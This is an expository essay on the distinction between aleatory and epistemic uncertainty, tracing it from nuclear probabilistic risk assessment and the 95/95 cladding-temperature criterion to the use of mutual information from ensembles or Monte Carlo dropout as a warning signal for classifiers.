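# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, from nuclear risk assessment to mutual information as a warning signal for classifiers

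## The question and the terms it needs

Risk analysts and machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into two types. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness that more knowledge can't remove, such as the roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Engineers who calculate the risk of nuclear accidents use the distinction to classify what they don't know about a plant. Machine-learning researchers adopted it in the 2010s and added formulas, which let a program compute a value of each type for a single neural network prediction.

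Suppose a hospital runs an image classifier, a neural network that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Its developers trained it on scans from two makes of machine. The hospital then buys a machine of a third make, whose images have a different contrast and grain, and the classifier labels the first new scan "no tumour" with 99% confidence. Predictions with that confidence were right about 99 times in 100 on the old machines, but nobody knows yet how often they will be right on the new one. This case is invented, but Gal (2016) describes a similar one in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, where MRI scans contain structures that never occurred in a diagnostic system's training data.

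Can the hospital use a number computed from the model alone, without the true diagnosis or a second reader, as a warning not to trust this prediction? A common candidate is mutual information, which measures how much several predictions for the same scan disagree. Whether it works depends a good deal on what is wrong with the scan.

### Four kinds of doubtful input

Some inputs are ambiguous. If a faint shadow is a tumour in half of the patients who have it, then 50% is the correct output, and another thousand scans of the same sort will not improve on it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with two clouds of points that overlap when the classifier has only one measurement of each point and separate when it has a second. For the hospital, the second measurement would be a different test, such as a biopsy.

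Classifiers also make mistakes on data from a familiar source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that the network EfficientNet misclassified. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other "stone wall" with a probability of 88%.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data. Gal's example is a photo of a cat uploaded to a website that identifies dog breeds, where every available answer is wrong. The scan from the new machine is a milder case. It has a right answer, and the classifier may even give it, but there is no longer evidence that the classifier's outputs are reliable.

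An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. The alteration can be tiny. In a film review that Hüllermeier and Waegeman reprint from earlier work, replacing "this sorry movie" with "that sorry movie" changes a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. Such an error is not due to chance, because the attacker searched for a change that would cause it.

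These kinds overlap. A classifier that must name one class for the half-and-half shadow will be wrong half the time, and any count of ordinary mistakes will include those errors.

### From one prediction to many

For each input, a classifier computes a raw score for every class. A function called softmax turns these scores into a probability vector, a list of positive numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so raw scores of 4.6 and 0 become 0.99 and 0.01. The 99% in the hospital means only that one raw score exceeded the other by 4.6. Gal warns that people often mistake this output for the model's confidence. He sketches a two-class problem in which the raw score fits the training data and keeps rising beyond them, so the softmax output is almost 1 at a point far from any data.

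Shannon entropy condenses a probability vector into one number that is high when the probability is spread out:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a 99/1 prediction has 0.056, and a completely certain prediction has 0. More classes allow higher values, up to 2.303 for ten equally likely classes. The prediction for the scan from the new machine therefore has an entropy of 0.056, the same as for a scan from an old machine with the same output, and a warning based on the entropy of this single prediction would stay off.

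A single vector also can't show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. Senge, Bösner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin in *Reliable Classification*. Someone who knows that the coin is fair puts the chance of heads at one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and treats every possible bias as equally likely, averages over the biases and also gets one half. The entropy is 0.693 in both cases, but the second person would learn a lot about the coin from a few hundred tosses, while the first would learn nothing.

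To separate the two cases one has to keep the range of models that the data allow. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data. The posterior over the weights is a probability distribution that grades all these settings. It starts from a prior, $p(w)$, which describes what is plausible before any data, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the training data $D$:

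$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

A full Bayesian prediction runs the input through the network at every setting of its weights and averages the results, weighting each by the posterior probability of its setting. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that with unlimited data the posterior would concentrate and the epistemic uncertainty would vanish. For all but the smallest networks, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so practitioners approximate it with a handful of samples.

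A deep ensemble is the more direct substitute. It is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Each network produces a probability vector for the new input, and one then compares and averages these vectors. Gillis and Trappenberg credit the method to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017 and treat it as the gold standard for quality. Its drawback is that five networks take about five times as much training as one.

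Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at every step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so repeated runs on one input give slightly different predictions. Under certain assumptions, these predictions are draws from an approximate posterior. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, switched off units with probability 0.2 and ran each image 50 times. One pass over an image took their network 150 milliseconds, so 50 passes could slow prediction to more than seven seconds per image.

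Averaging several predictions for one input loses information about how much they differ. If four networks have all learned that half of shadows like the ambiguous one are tumours, each gives 50/50 for it. If two networks give 99% for "tumour" on the scan from the new machine and the other two give 99% for "no tumour", the average is also 50/50, even though the predictions differ sharply. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged vector minus the average entropy of the separate ones, is zero for the shadow and large for the scan. The shadow's uncertainty is usually interpreted as aleatory and the scan's as epistemic.

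The four networks could also all give 99% for "no tumour" on the new scan. They learned from the same images, so whatever misleads one of them on an unfamiliar contrast may mislead the others too. Disagreement would then be close to zero, and so would mutual information. The same can happen with an ordinary mistake, if every network picked up a misleading pattern in the training data, and an attacker can search for an alteration that shifts all four predictions at once. A measure of disagreement should therefore ignore ambiguous inputs by design, but it can catch unfamiliar inputs, ordinary mistakes and attacks only when the networks' predictions differ, and experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

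In an early test on unfamiliar inputs, Kendall and Gal trained a network to label the parts of road scenes and then ran it on pictures of rooms. Their epistemic measure here, the variance of the raw scores across dropout runs, rose almost ninefold, from 0.00136 to 0.0118. Their aleatory measure also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264, which does not fit well with their conclusion that aleatory uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data (it did stay roughly level in a companion experiment on estimating distances). The change from roads to rooms is also far larger than the change from one make of scanner to another.

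### Grading a warning score

Researchers usually grade such a score by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". They pair every input known to be bad with every input known to be good. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the bad input has the higher score, with ties counting half. If two bad inputs score 0.6 and 0.3, and three good ones score 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, the bad input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every bad input above every good one gives 1.

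The experimenter chooses what counts as "bad". It can mean wrong predictions, images from a foreign source, or attacks, and the same score can have a high AUROC for one of these and a poor one for another. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. It therefore does not determine the score at which the hospital should call a radiologist.

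When there is no sharp line between good and bad, but two quantities should rise and fall together, rank correlation measures how closely they do. It ranks the values of each quantity and computes the correlation between the ranks. The result ranges from −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are identical.

Senge and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty using records of 1,199 patients with chest pain. They based their measure on how far some plausible model supports each of the two diagnoses, rather than on mutual information. Five yes-or-no attributes sorted the patients into 32 possible groups, and the researchers expected more epistemic uncertainty about the smaller groups. For a classifier that tabulates how often each group had heart disease, the rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and group size was −0.91, close to a perfect inverse order. For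 logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up a fixed contribution from each attribute, it was only −0.15. The researchers had expected a gap, because logistic regression's built-in assumption lets it use data from large groups to make predictions about small ones. Still, the two models gave quite different amounts of epistemic uncertainty on the same records, although their accuracy was almost equal, at about 92%.

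### How the two words reached machine learning

"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The contrast is much older than its use in engineering, and Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find it at the start of probability theory. Pascal and Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, which could end differently each time. Soon afterwards Pascal framed belief in God as a bet on whether God exists. That fact is fixed, so the uncertainty lies entirely in the person betting. Historians of probability later used "aleatory" for probability as a stable frequency and "epistemic" for probability as a degree of belief.

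Risk analysts then applied the words to the uncertainties in a model. Stephen Hora did so in 1996, with an example from hazardous waste management. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023), he already argued that the two kinds often cannot be clearly separated. The vocabulary took time to settle. *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) lists other names for each kind, including "stochastic", "irreducible" and "Type A" for aleatory uncertainty and "subjective", "reducible" and "Type B" for epistemic. Its example of aleatory uncertainty is the weather at the moment of an accident in a chemical plant, which is random as far as anyone can predict. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is the average permeability of a body of rock, which has one value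 that nobody knows exactly.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The label therefore depends on the modeller and can change while the world stays the same. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies chapter on earthquake hazard, illustrates this with a coin toss. The uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, yet no rational person would bet differently.

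Senge and colleagues brought the distinction to machine learning in 2014, citing Hora. Their motive was practical, since a doctor who knows that the doubt about a diagnosis comes from missing knowledge can consult the literature or a colleague before deciding. Gal adopted both terms two years later, using the spelling "aleatoric" that the field has kept, but avoided the labels "reducible" and "irreducible" because a more precise instrument can reduce aleatory uncertainty too. Kendall and Gal cited Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for the two types, and modeled aleatory uncertainty as a distribution over a neural network's outputs and epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over its weights.

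The word "knowledge" has come to have a narrower meaning. According to Gruber and colleagues, Hora used it to cover the behaviour of the whole system, and an analyst could add to it by consulting experts, measuring further variables or finding a better form of model. Deep learning researchers tend to assume that the network is flexible enough for some setting of its weights to represent the true relationship. On that assumption, the only thing left to learn is which setting is right, and more training data will reveal it.

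## How nuclear risk assessment classifies uncertainty and covers it with margins

Nuclear engineers still use "knowledge" in its wider sense, so what they don't know about a reactor includes the true failure rate of a valve, the right formula for a spreading fire, and accidents that nobody has imagined. They face these unknowns in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a calculation of how often accidents are expected to happen at a plant and how serious they would be. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage the fuel in the reactor core.

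Such accidents are too rare to count at any one plant, so analysts calculate their frequency from more common events. They start with an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, and draw an event tree that branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Every path through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends in a safe state or in core damage. Analysts work out the branch probabilities with fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to basic events, such as a pump that doesn't start or an operator who skips a step, and show which combinations of them are enough to cause it. Finally, they add up the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage, across all the event trees, as described in *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

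Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 25 years, and that it has two emergency diesel generators. In the NRC figures for the whole industry, such generators failed in 214 of 75,452 trials, or 0.28%. If the two generators fail independently of each other, both fail in about 8 of every million power losses. If the operators then can't restore power in time in one case out of ten, this sequence damages the core about once in 31 million years. (Only the generator data are real.)

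A batch of bad fuel that stopped both generators in one trial out of 10,000 would make their joint failure more than 13 times as likely as if they failed independently, so analysts model such common causes separately. They have good reason to be careful with power supplies, because the loss of both grid and emergency power contributes up to 70% or more of the core damage frequency in plant risk models, according to Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*.

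*Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (2018) explains that nobody can check a finished PRA model by experiment, because its result is the likelihood of a disaster. It describes these models as coarse approximations. The standard trees treat basic events as statistically independent and can't properly represent repairs or the order in which things happen. Richer models require so much computation that industry seldom uses them.

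### A random model with an uncertain rate

Event trees and fault trees describe aleatory uncertainty. Even an analyst who knew every failure rate exactly could not say in which year the grid will fail or whether a generator will start that day. But the failure rates themselves come from limited data, and this adds epistemic uncertainty. PRA analysts put the two together in what the NRC lecture calls the "probability of frequency" convention. They assume that a component fails on some fixed long-run fraction $p$ of demands, and they describe what they believe about $p$ with a second distribution, $\pi(p)$. The probability of $n$ failures in $m$ demands is then

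$$P(n \text{ in } m) = \int_0^1 \binom{m}{n}\, p^n (1-p)^{m-n}\, \pi(p)\, dp$$

The part before $\pi(p)$ is the aleatory model, the formula for the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The distribution $\pi(p)$ is epistemic and narrows as data accumulate. Together they form a second-order distribution, a distribution over probabilities. Machine-learning researchers use the same construction for a classifier's outputs.

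The NRC's failure counts show how much the width of $\pi(p)$ can vary. The ranges below are for an analyst who starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely and then updates on the data with Bayes' rule. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, $\pi(p)$ is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$.

| Component | Failures | Trials | Observed share | Middle 90% of the distribution | Top of range divided by bottom |
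|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive valves | 3 | 713 | 0.42% | 0.19% to 1.08% | 5.6 |
| Station-blackout diesel generators | 12 | 419 | 2.86% | 1.8% to 4.6% | 2.5 |
| Emergency diesel generators | 214 | 75,452 | 0.28% | 0.25% to 0.32% | 1.3 |

An analyst who knows only that explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials can't say whether the true rate is one in 500 or one in 100. For emergency diesel generators, the range is narrow enough to ignore in most calculations. The relative width of the range depends mainly on the number of failures. A random count of $k$ rare events typically varies by about $\sqrt{k}$, which is 58% of the count for the valves' 3 failures and 7% for the emergency diesel generators' 214. The station-blackout generators have a narrower relative range than the valves, despite fewer trials, because they had more failures.

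A narrow range can still be wrong for a particular plant, because the generator data come from the whole industry. The NRC lecturers warn that pooling data increases confidence about the population but not necessarily about the plant under study. A poorly maintained generator may fail far more often than 0.32% of the time, and another 75,000 trials elsewhere would make the analyst more confident in that figure without making it more accurate for that generator.

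### Uncertain numbers, uncertain models and omissions

Doubt about $p$ is one of three kinds of epistemic uncertainty in nuclear practice. Bensi and colleagues trace the division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s, and the NRC's current guidance, NUREG-1855, also uses it. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (second edition; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes parameter uncertainty, about the numbers in a model, from model uncertainty, about its form, and from completeness uncertainty, about what it leaves out. Analysts handle each differently, and only parameter uncertainty routinely gets a probability distribution.

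To represent parameter uncertainty, the analyst gives each important basic event a distribution like those in the table, or asks experts for one if there are too few data. A computer then draws a value of $p$ for every event and calculates the core damage frequency, repeating this many times to produce a distribution of frequencies.

Suppose that an accident requires two explosive valves of the same type to fail. The valves don't influence each other physically, but the analyst has one set of data for both, so if the true failure rate is higher than expected, it is higher for both. The computer must therefore use the same draw of $p$ for each valve. With the distribution from the table, separate draws give an average probability of 3.1 in 100,000 that both valves fail, and a shared draw gives 3.9 in 100,000, a quarter more. For three valves the increase is 87%. For two emergency diesel generators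 it is less than half a percent, because the analyst knows their failure rate so well. Drouin and colleagues call this link through shared data the "state-of-knowledge correlation" and warn that analysts who ignore it will underestimate both the average risk and its uncertainty.

NRC reviewers then compare the mean of the resulting distribution with an acceptance guideline, a ceiling on the risk or on the increase in risk that a proposed change to a plant may cause. If the mean is about a tenth of the ceiling or less, a qualitative argument that the uncertainties don't affect the decision is generally enough. If the mean is near the ceiling, reviewers expect the operator to take compensating measures, and they will probably audit the model. If it is well above the ceiling, they typically reject the change unless it lowers the plant's overall risk.

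If the mean is safely below the ceiling but the 95th percentile is close to it, Drouin and colleagues still have reviewers go by the mean. A wide distribution affects the decision indirectly, because distributions of failure rates usually have a long upper tail that pulls the mean up. For the explosive valves, the median is 0.51% and the mean is 0.56%. A regulator who compared the 95th percentile with the same ceiling would be stricter about poorly understood equipment.

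Model uncertainty arises when experts could represent part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct. They may disagree about how a coolant pump's seals behave once they lose cooling, or whether an emergency system needs one of its two pumps or both. The answer to the second question changes the fault tree itself. If each pump fails 0.28% of the time, a system that needs only one pump fails about 8 times in a million, and a system that needs both fails 0.57% of the time, or about 700 times as often. The remaining uncertainty about the 0.28% matters little compared with that difference.

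Analysts could give each rival model a weight and average over them. Drouin and colleagues say this is not typical, and name two exceptions, a 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants and a method for assessing earthquake hazards. Analysts usually choose one model and then run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with credible alternatives. If an alternative would bring the result up to the acceptance guideline, the assumption it replaces counts as "key", and the operator has to justify the application despite it.

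Analysts may skip these alternatives if there is a consensus model that is published, peer-reviewed and widely adopted. That saves a lot of work, but it also removes the uncertainty from the calculation even though nobody has learned more about the plant. The model may be wrong, and the NRC lecture raises the question of when a flawed consensus model could be good enough. As an example of how far off a physical model can be, the lecture includes a comparison of experiments with a formula for how fast fire spreads along electric cables. The median ratio of actual to predicted speed was 14.8, and 90% of the fitted distribution lay between 3.8 and 56.9. In that case the researchers could measure the error and add it to the calculation as another distribution, but according to the lecture, this approach has had only limited use in practice.

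The boundary between parameter and model uncertainty is not sharp. A different parameter value can amount to a slightly different model, and Drouin and colleagues concede that there is arguably no precise distinction. They still distinguish the two because analysts treat them differently.

Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model omits, and some omissions are deliberate. A plant may have no earthquake model, or its PRA may cover operation at power but not shutdowns. The NRC lecture also lists sabotage, design errors, safety culture and "errors of commission", in which operators do something harmful rather than fail to do something useful.

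When analysts know that their model omits something, they can use a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome. For example, they might assume that any fire in a room destroys everything in it and that the sprinklers never work. If fires in that room still contribute negligibly to the core damage frequency, the analysts can leave them out of the model. A conservative analysis makes pessimistic assumptions, but not the worst possible ones. It might raise the probability of an operator error, for example, where a bounding analysis would set it to 1.

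A bounding analysis is reliable only if the analyst's list of outcomes includes the worst one. Drouin and colleagues give the example of pipe breaks that drain coolant from the reactor. An analysis of only those breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide would not bound the risk, because a smaller or larger break might be worse. Worst-case assumptions are useful for showing that a risk is small, but they are poor for ranking risks because they can exaggerate some contributors to the total and so hide others.

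None of this works for an omission that nobody has noticed, because analysts can't assign a distribution, an alternative model or a worst case to an accident mechanism they don't know about. Drouin and colleagues leave such mechanisms to three general precautions: defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection; monitoring the plant's performance so that problems show up early; and keeping safety margins.

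### Safety margins and the 59 runs

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the load on a component and its capacity, the load at which it fails. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) draws load and capacity as two bell-shaped curves, since neither is known exactly. The further apart the curves are, the less likely the load is to exceed the capacity. Running a reactor at higher power can increase the load, and ageing can reduce the capacity, so a margin that was large when the plant opened may shrink.

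Margins can protect against effects that nobody has identified. If a component fails at 1,200 °C and the calculated temperature is 1,100 °C, the plant can tolerate an unknown effect that adds 60 °C. That margin doesn't protect against a flood that disables the emergency generators, because engineers can't represent the flood as an increase in the assumed temperature. They also can't calculate how large a margin unknown effects require. They therefore need the other two precautions as well.

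The 1,200 °C figure comes from a real rule. When a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, heat up. Operators must show in advance that the peak cladding temperature would stay below this limit. Engineers used to do this by building pessimistic assumptions into the calculation. The calculated temperature was probably too high, but they couldn't say by how much.

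By 1983 the NRC's staff wanted to let companies use statistics to justify relaxing some of these assumptions, as the NRC's *Item C 4 Statistical Methods ECCS Analysis* records. The staff were also preparing a rule change, which the commission approved in 1988. The new rule allows a best-estimate calculation, which is as realistic as possible, if engineers account for the uncertainty in the result. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2013) cites this rule as an example of regulators recognising the importance of uncertainty in complex computer codes. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives the modern form of the criterion, which requires the peak cladding temperature to stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%, at a stated level of statistical confidence.

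That level is usually 95% too, so engineers call the criterion "95/95". They apply it with a program that simulates the accident and whose inputs are uncertain. For each run, they draw every input at random from its distribution and note the peak temperature. The true 95th percentile of these temperatures is unknown, but by definition any single run has a 95% chance of falling below it. The chance that 59 independent runs all fall below it is $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.9%. The chance that at least one of them lands above it is therefore

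$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.951$$

So engineers can run the program 59 times and take the highest temperature. With 95% confidence, that temperature is above the true 95th percentile, and if it is below 1,200 °C, the plant meets the criterion. Fifty-eight runs would give only 94.9% confidence, and 99% confidence takes 90 runs. The method is named after the statistician Samuel Wilks. It requires no assumption about the shape of the temperature distribution, and the number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain. That makes it attractive when a single run takes a lot of computation. According to Hallee, many of the methods that industry has developed and the NRC has accepted use Wilks's formula or a similar one.

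The first 95 means that at least 95% of the possible outcomes lie below the reported temperature. The second is the percentage confidence in that claim, which allows for the chance that all 59 runs drew mild cases. More runs increase this confidence but don't add to what is known about the reactor.

The highest of 59 runs also tends to be well above the percentile it is used to estimate. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the method on a normal distribution, whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The estimate from 59 runs was 2.313, or 41% too high. They warn that this may make results overly conservative. The excess adds margin, but its size varies by chance between sets of runs, and in about one analysis in twenty there is none.

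More seriously, the guarantee covers only the uncertainties that the engineers put into the program. If the program leaves out a physical effect that heats the cladding, all 59 runs leave it out, and adding more runs wouldn't help. Several networks trained on the same images can share a mistake in much the same way. The 1,200 °C limit and any margin between it and the highest run have to allow for such omissions.

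### Does the label matter?

Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic can depend on the question. The NRC lecturers explain this with a crack in a weld. How fast the crack grows depends on local conditions such as the copper content of the metal and the shape of the flaw. An analyst asking about a weld picked at random would treat these conditions as aleatory, because they vary from place to place. If the question is about one particular weld, the uncertainty is epistemic, because somebody could in principle measure the conditions there.

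Some risk analysts regard all uncertainty as epistemic. On this subjective view, which the NRC lecture also presents, a probability always measures somebody's degree of belief, and the aleatory model is a useful way to organise and quantify that belief. George Apostolakis, a leading nuclear risk analyst, argued in the journal *Science* in 1990 that subjective probability is the right framework for safety assessments because they must combine expert opinion with scarce data. Bensi and colleagues found a similar position in ecology, where one classification puts inherent randomness under epistemic uncertainty on the grounds that processes only look random to people who lack information.

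Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, hold that the two uncertainties have fundamentally different meanings but find them hard to separate. For example, an engineer who designs a building for random winds has to estimate the wind's statistics from historical records, so the model of the randomness is also uncertain and improves as the records grow.

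Those who keep the distinction mostly defend it as useful. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend it on pragmatic grounds, even though their labels depend on the modeller. In earthquake studies, the committee whose method the National Academies reviewed wanted analysts to keep the two types separate throughout and to show users the full epistemic uncertainty. The NRC lecturers report that separating the two types is generally accepted and has helped with decisions, but they call the terminology "a source of angst".

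A more relaxed view is that an ambiguous label is harmless if it doesn't change a study's conclusions. Unwin and colleagues cite Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's 1996 article on six levels of treating uncertainty in risk analysis as a source for this. They tested the view at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, by relabelling the uncertainties in one calculation and checking the effect on the results.

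Their example was a weld in a pipe connected to the pressuriser, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. Cracks can form in such a weld and grow through it over decades. The researchers wanted to know what pressure the weld could withstand after 60 years. Their calculation consisted mostly of physical formulas with uncertain inputs, such as the stress left in the metal by welding. Unlike a PRA, it was not built around a random model of failures, so there was little precedent for deciding which inputs were aleatory.

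The calculation used two nested loops. The outer loop drew a set of values for the epistemic inputs 3,000 times. For each set, the inner loop kept those values fixed and drew the aleatory inputs 3,000 times, which gave nine million failure pressures. The procedure was repeated for eight ways of labelling the inputs, from all aleatory to almost all epistemic.

When they pooled all nine million pressures and ignored the loops, the labels made practically no difference. In every version, about 17% of the simulated welds had cracked right through and had a failure pressure of zero. This is expected because moving an input from one loop to the other doesn't change how often each of its values occurs.

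The results changed when the researchers kept the loops apart, averaging the failure pressure within each inner loop and examining how these averages varied across the outer loop. A cautious decision-maker might use the value that the average exceeds in 95% of the outer draws. This value varied by more than 30 megapascals between labellings, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals.

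A simpler invented case shows why. Suppose that a weld is equally likely to hold 40 or 80 megapascals. If the difference is aleatory, each inner loop contains equal numbers of both values and averages 60, so the analyst reports a mean strength of 60 with no epistemic uncertainty. If the difference is epistemic, the strength stays fixed within each inner loop, so half of the loops average 40 and half average 80, and a cautious analyst reports 40. The reports differ even though a single weld has a 50% chance of being weak in both cases.

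For a hundred welds, the two labels describe different physical situations. If strength varies randomly from weld to weld, about half are weak, but if all the welds share one unknown strength, perhaps because they came from the same batch of metal, either all are weak or none are. The explosive valves showed the same effect on a small scale. An analyst can therefore use either label when the decision depends on the overall chance that a single weld fails, but not when it depends on how many welds could fail together.

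Unwin and colleagues studied one simplified model and gave inputs a default range of plus or minus 10% where they had no published data, so the 30 megapascal figure is weak evidence about other components. However, any calculation that averages over one kind of uncertainty and reports the other would depend on how the uncertainties are labeled. Unwin and colleagues concluded that if analysts want to keep the distinction in models of this type, they need more consistent and defensible grounds for classifying uncertainties.

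## How mutual information is computed from an ensemble or dropout

In the pipe-weld study, the analysts had to decide for each input whether its uncertainty was epistemic. Machine-learning researchers instead use a formula that classifies disagreement between networks as epistemic and uncertainty within each network's prediction as aleatory.

### Splitting the entropy in two

Suppose that $M$ networks each produce a probability vector for one input, and that network $m$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_{m,c}$. Averaging the vectors gives $\bar p$, whose entropy is the predictive entropy:

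$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \log \bar p_c$$

The second form only writes out the average in front of the logarithm. Now replace $\log \bar p_c$ with $\log p_{m,c} - \log (p_{m,c}/\bar p_c)$, which has the same value. The sum then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \log \frac{p_{m,c}}{\bar p_c}$$

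The first part is the expected entropy, the average of the networks' separate entropies. The second is the mutual information, whose inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one network's vector from the average vector, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so mutual information is never negative and is zero only if every network gives the same vector.

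The identity is algebraic and holds for any set of vectors. Calling its two parts "aleatory" and "epistemic" requires assuming that the networks are a fair sample of the models that the training data allow.

### What a label would reveal

The mutual information of two quantities is the amount by which learning one is expected to reduce uncertainty about the other. Here the quantities are the correct label and the network's weights, so mutual information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the right weights. It is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from learning the label, because mutual information is the same in both directions.

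The hospital's scan illustrates the second reading. Suppose that half of the networks give "tumour" 99% and the other half give it 1%. Before any biopsy the two halves are equally credible, and the entropy over which half is right is 0.693 nats. If the biopsy finds a tumour, Bayes' rule multiplies each half's credibility by the probability it gave to that result. The first half rises to 99%, the second falls to 1%, and the entropy drops to 0.056 nats. A negative biopsy swaps the two percentages and gives the same entropy. Either way the label removes 0.637 nats, which is the mutual information. If all the networks had given "tumour" 50%, neither result would change the credibility of either half, so the label would provide no information about the weights.

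This reading predates neural network ensembles. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley used Shannon's entropy to measure how much information an experiment provides about an unknown parameter. He had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A hospital that decides whether to call a radiologist based on the same quantity is using it for a different purpose.

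MacKay (1992) applied the idea to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. A learner that can choose its next training example should prefer the one it expects to be most informative. MacKay's criteria all assume that the model can represent the truth, which he warned might be their main weakness.

His approach was also hard to compute, because the entropy of a distribution over many parameters is usually intractable. The learner would also have to update that distribution for every candidate input and every possible label, so 10,000 unlabelled scans with two possible diagnoses would require 20,000 updates. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) avoided both problems. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could calculate it from the entropies of the predicted labels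 instead, which requires only the current distribution over the parameters. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), because it picks inputs for which the average prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident. A learner that picks by predictive entropy alone can keep choosing ambiguous inputs, where more labels help little.

The two parts got their names later, when Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) called expected entropy aleatory and mutual information epistemic in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. They tested the split on simulated problems in which a network predicts a number. In one, 750 training points lay in three clumps along a noisy curve. Mutual information was highest in the gaps between the clumps, but predictive entropy did not identify the gaps. They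 then used each measure to choose new training points over 150 rounds. Choosing by mutual information gave clearly better predictions on two of three problems and about the same on the third, where the two measures behaved alike.

These experiments are good evidence that mutual information can show where to collect data, but weaker evidence that it can show which predictions are wrong, since none of them tested that. The score also depended on more than how scarce the data were. In the third simulation, it was highest in a corner where the system's behaviour was hard to learn, although the data were thinnest in a different corner.

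### The calculation and its cost

For one input, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run the input through each of $M$ trained networks, or $M$ times through one network with dropout left on, and keep the $M$ probability vectors.
2. Average the vectors class by class.
3. Calculate the entropy of the average. This is the predictive entropy.
4. Calculate the entropy of each separate vector and average the results. This is the expected entropy.
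5. Subtract the expected entropy from the predictive entropy.

Step 1 takes nearly all the computation because it requires $M$ forward passes (complete runs of an input through a network). The remaining steps take a few operations for each class in each vector, which Gillis and Trappenberg write as $O(MC)$ for $C$ classes. For ten networks and 1,000 classes, that is tens of thousands of operations, far fewer than a single pass through a modern image network.

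Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that ensembles usually have five to ten members because each has to be trained. Extra samples take less computation with dropout. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) used 20 passes to classify photographs of cats and dogs. They applied dropout only to the last layers, on top of a fixed network trained earlier. The fixed network produces the same output on every pass for a given image, so an engineer can run it once and repeat only the last layers.

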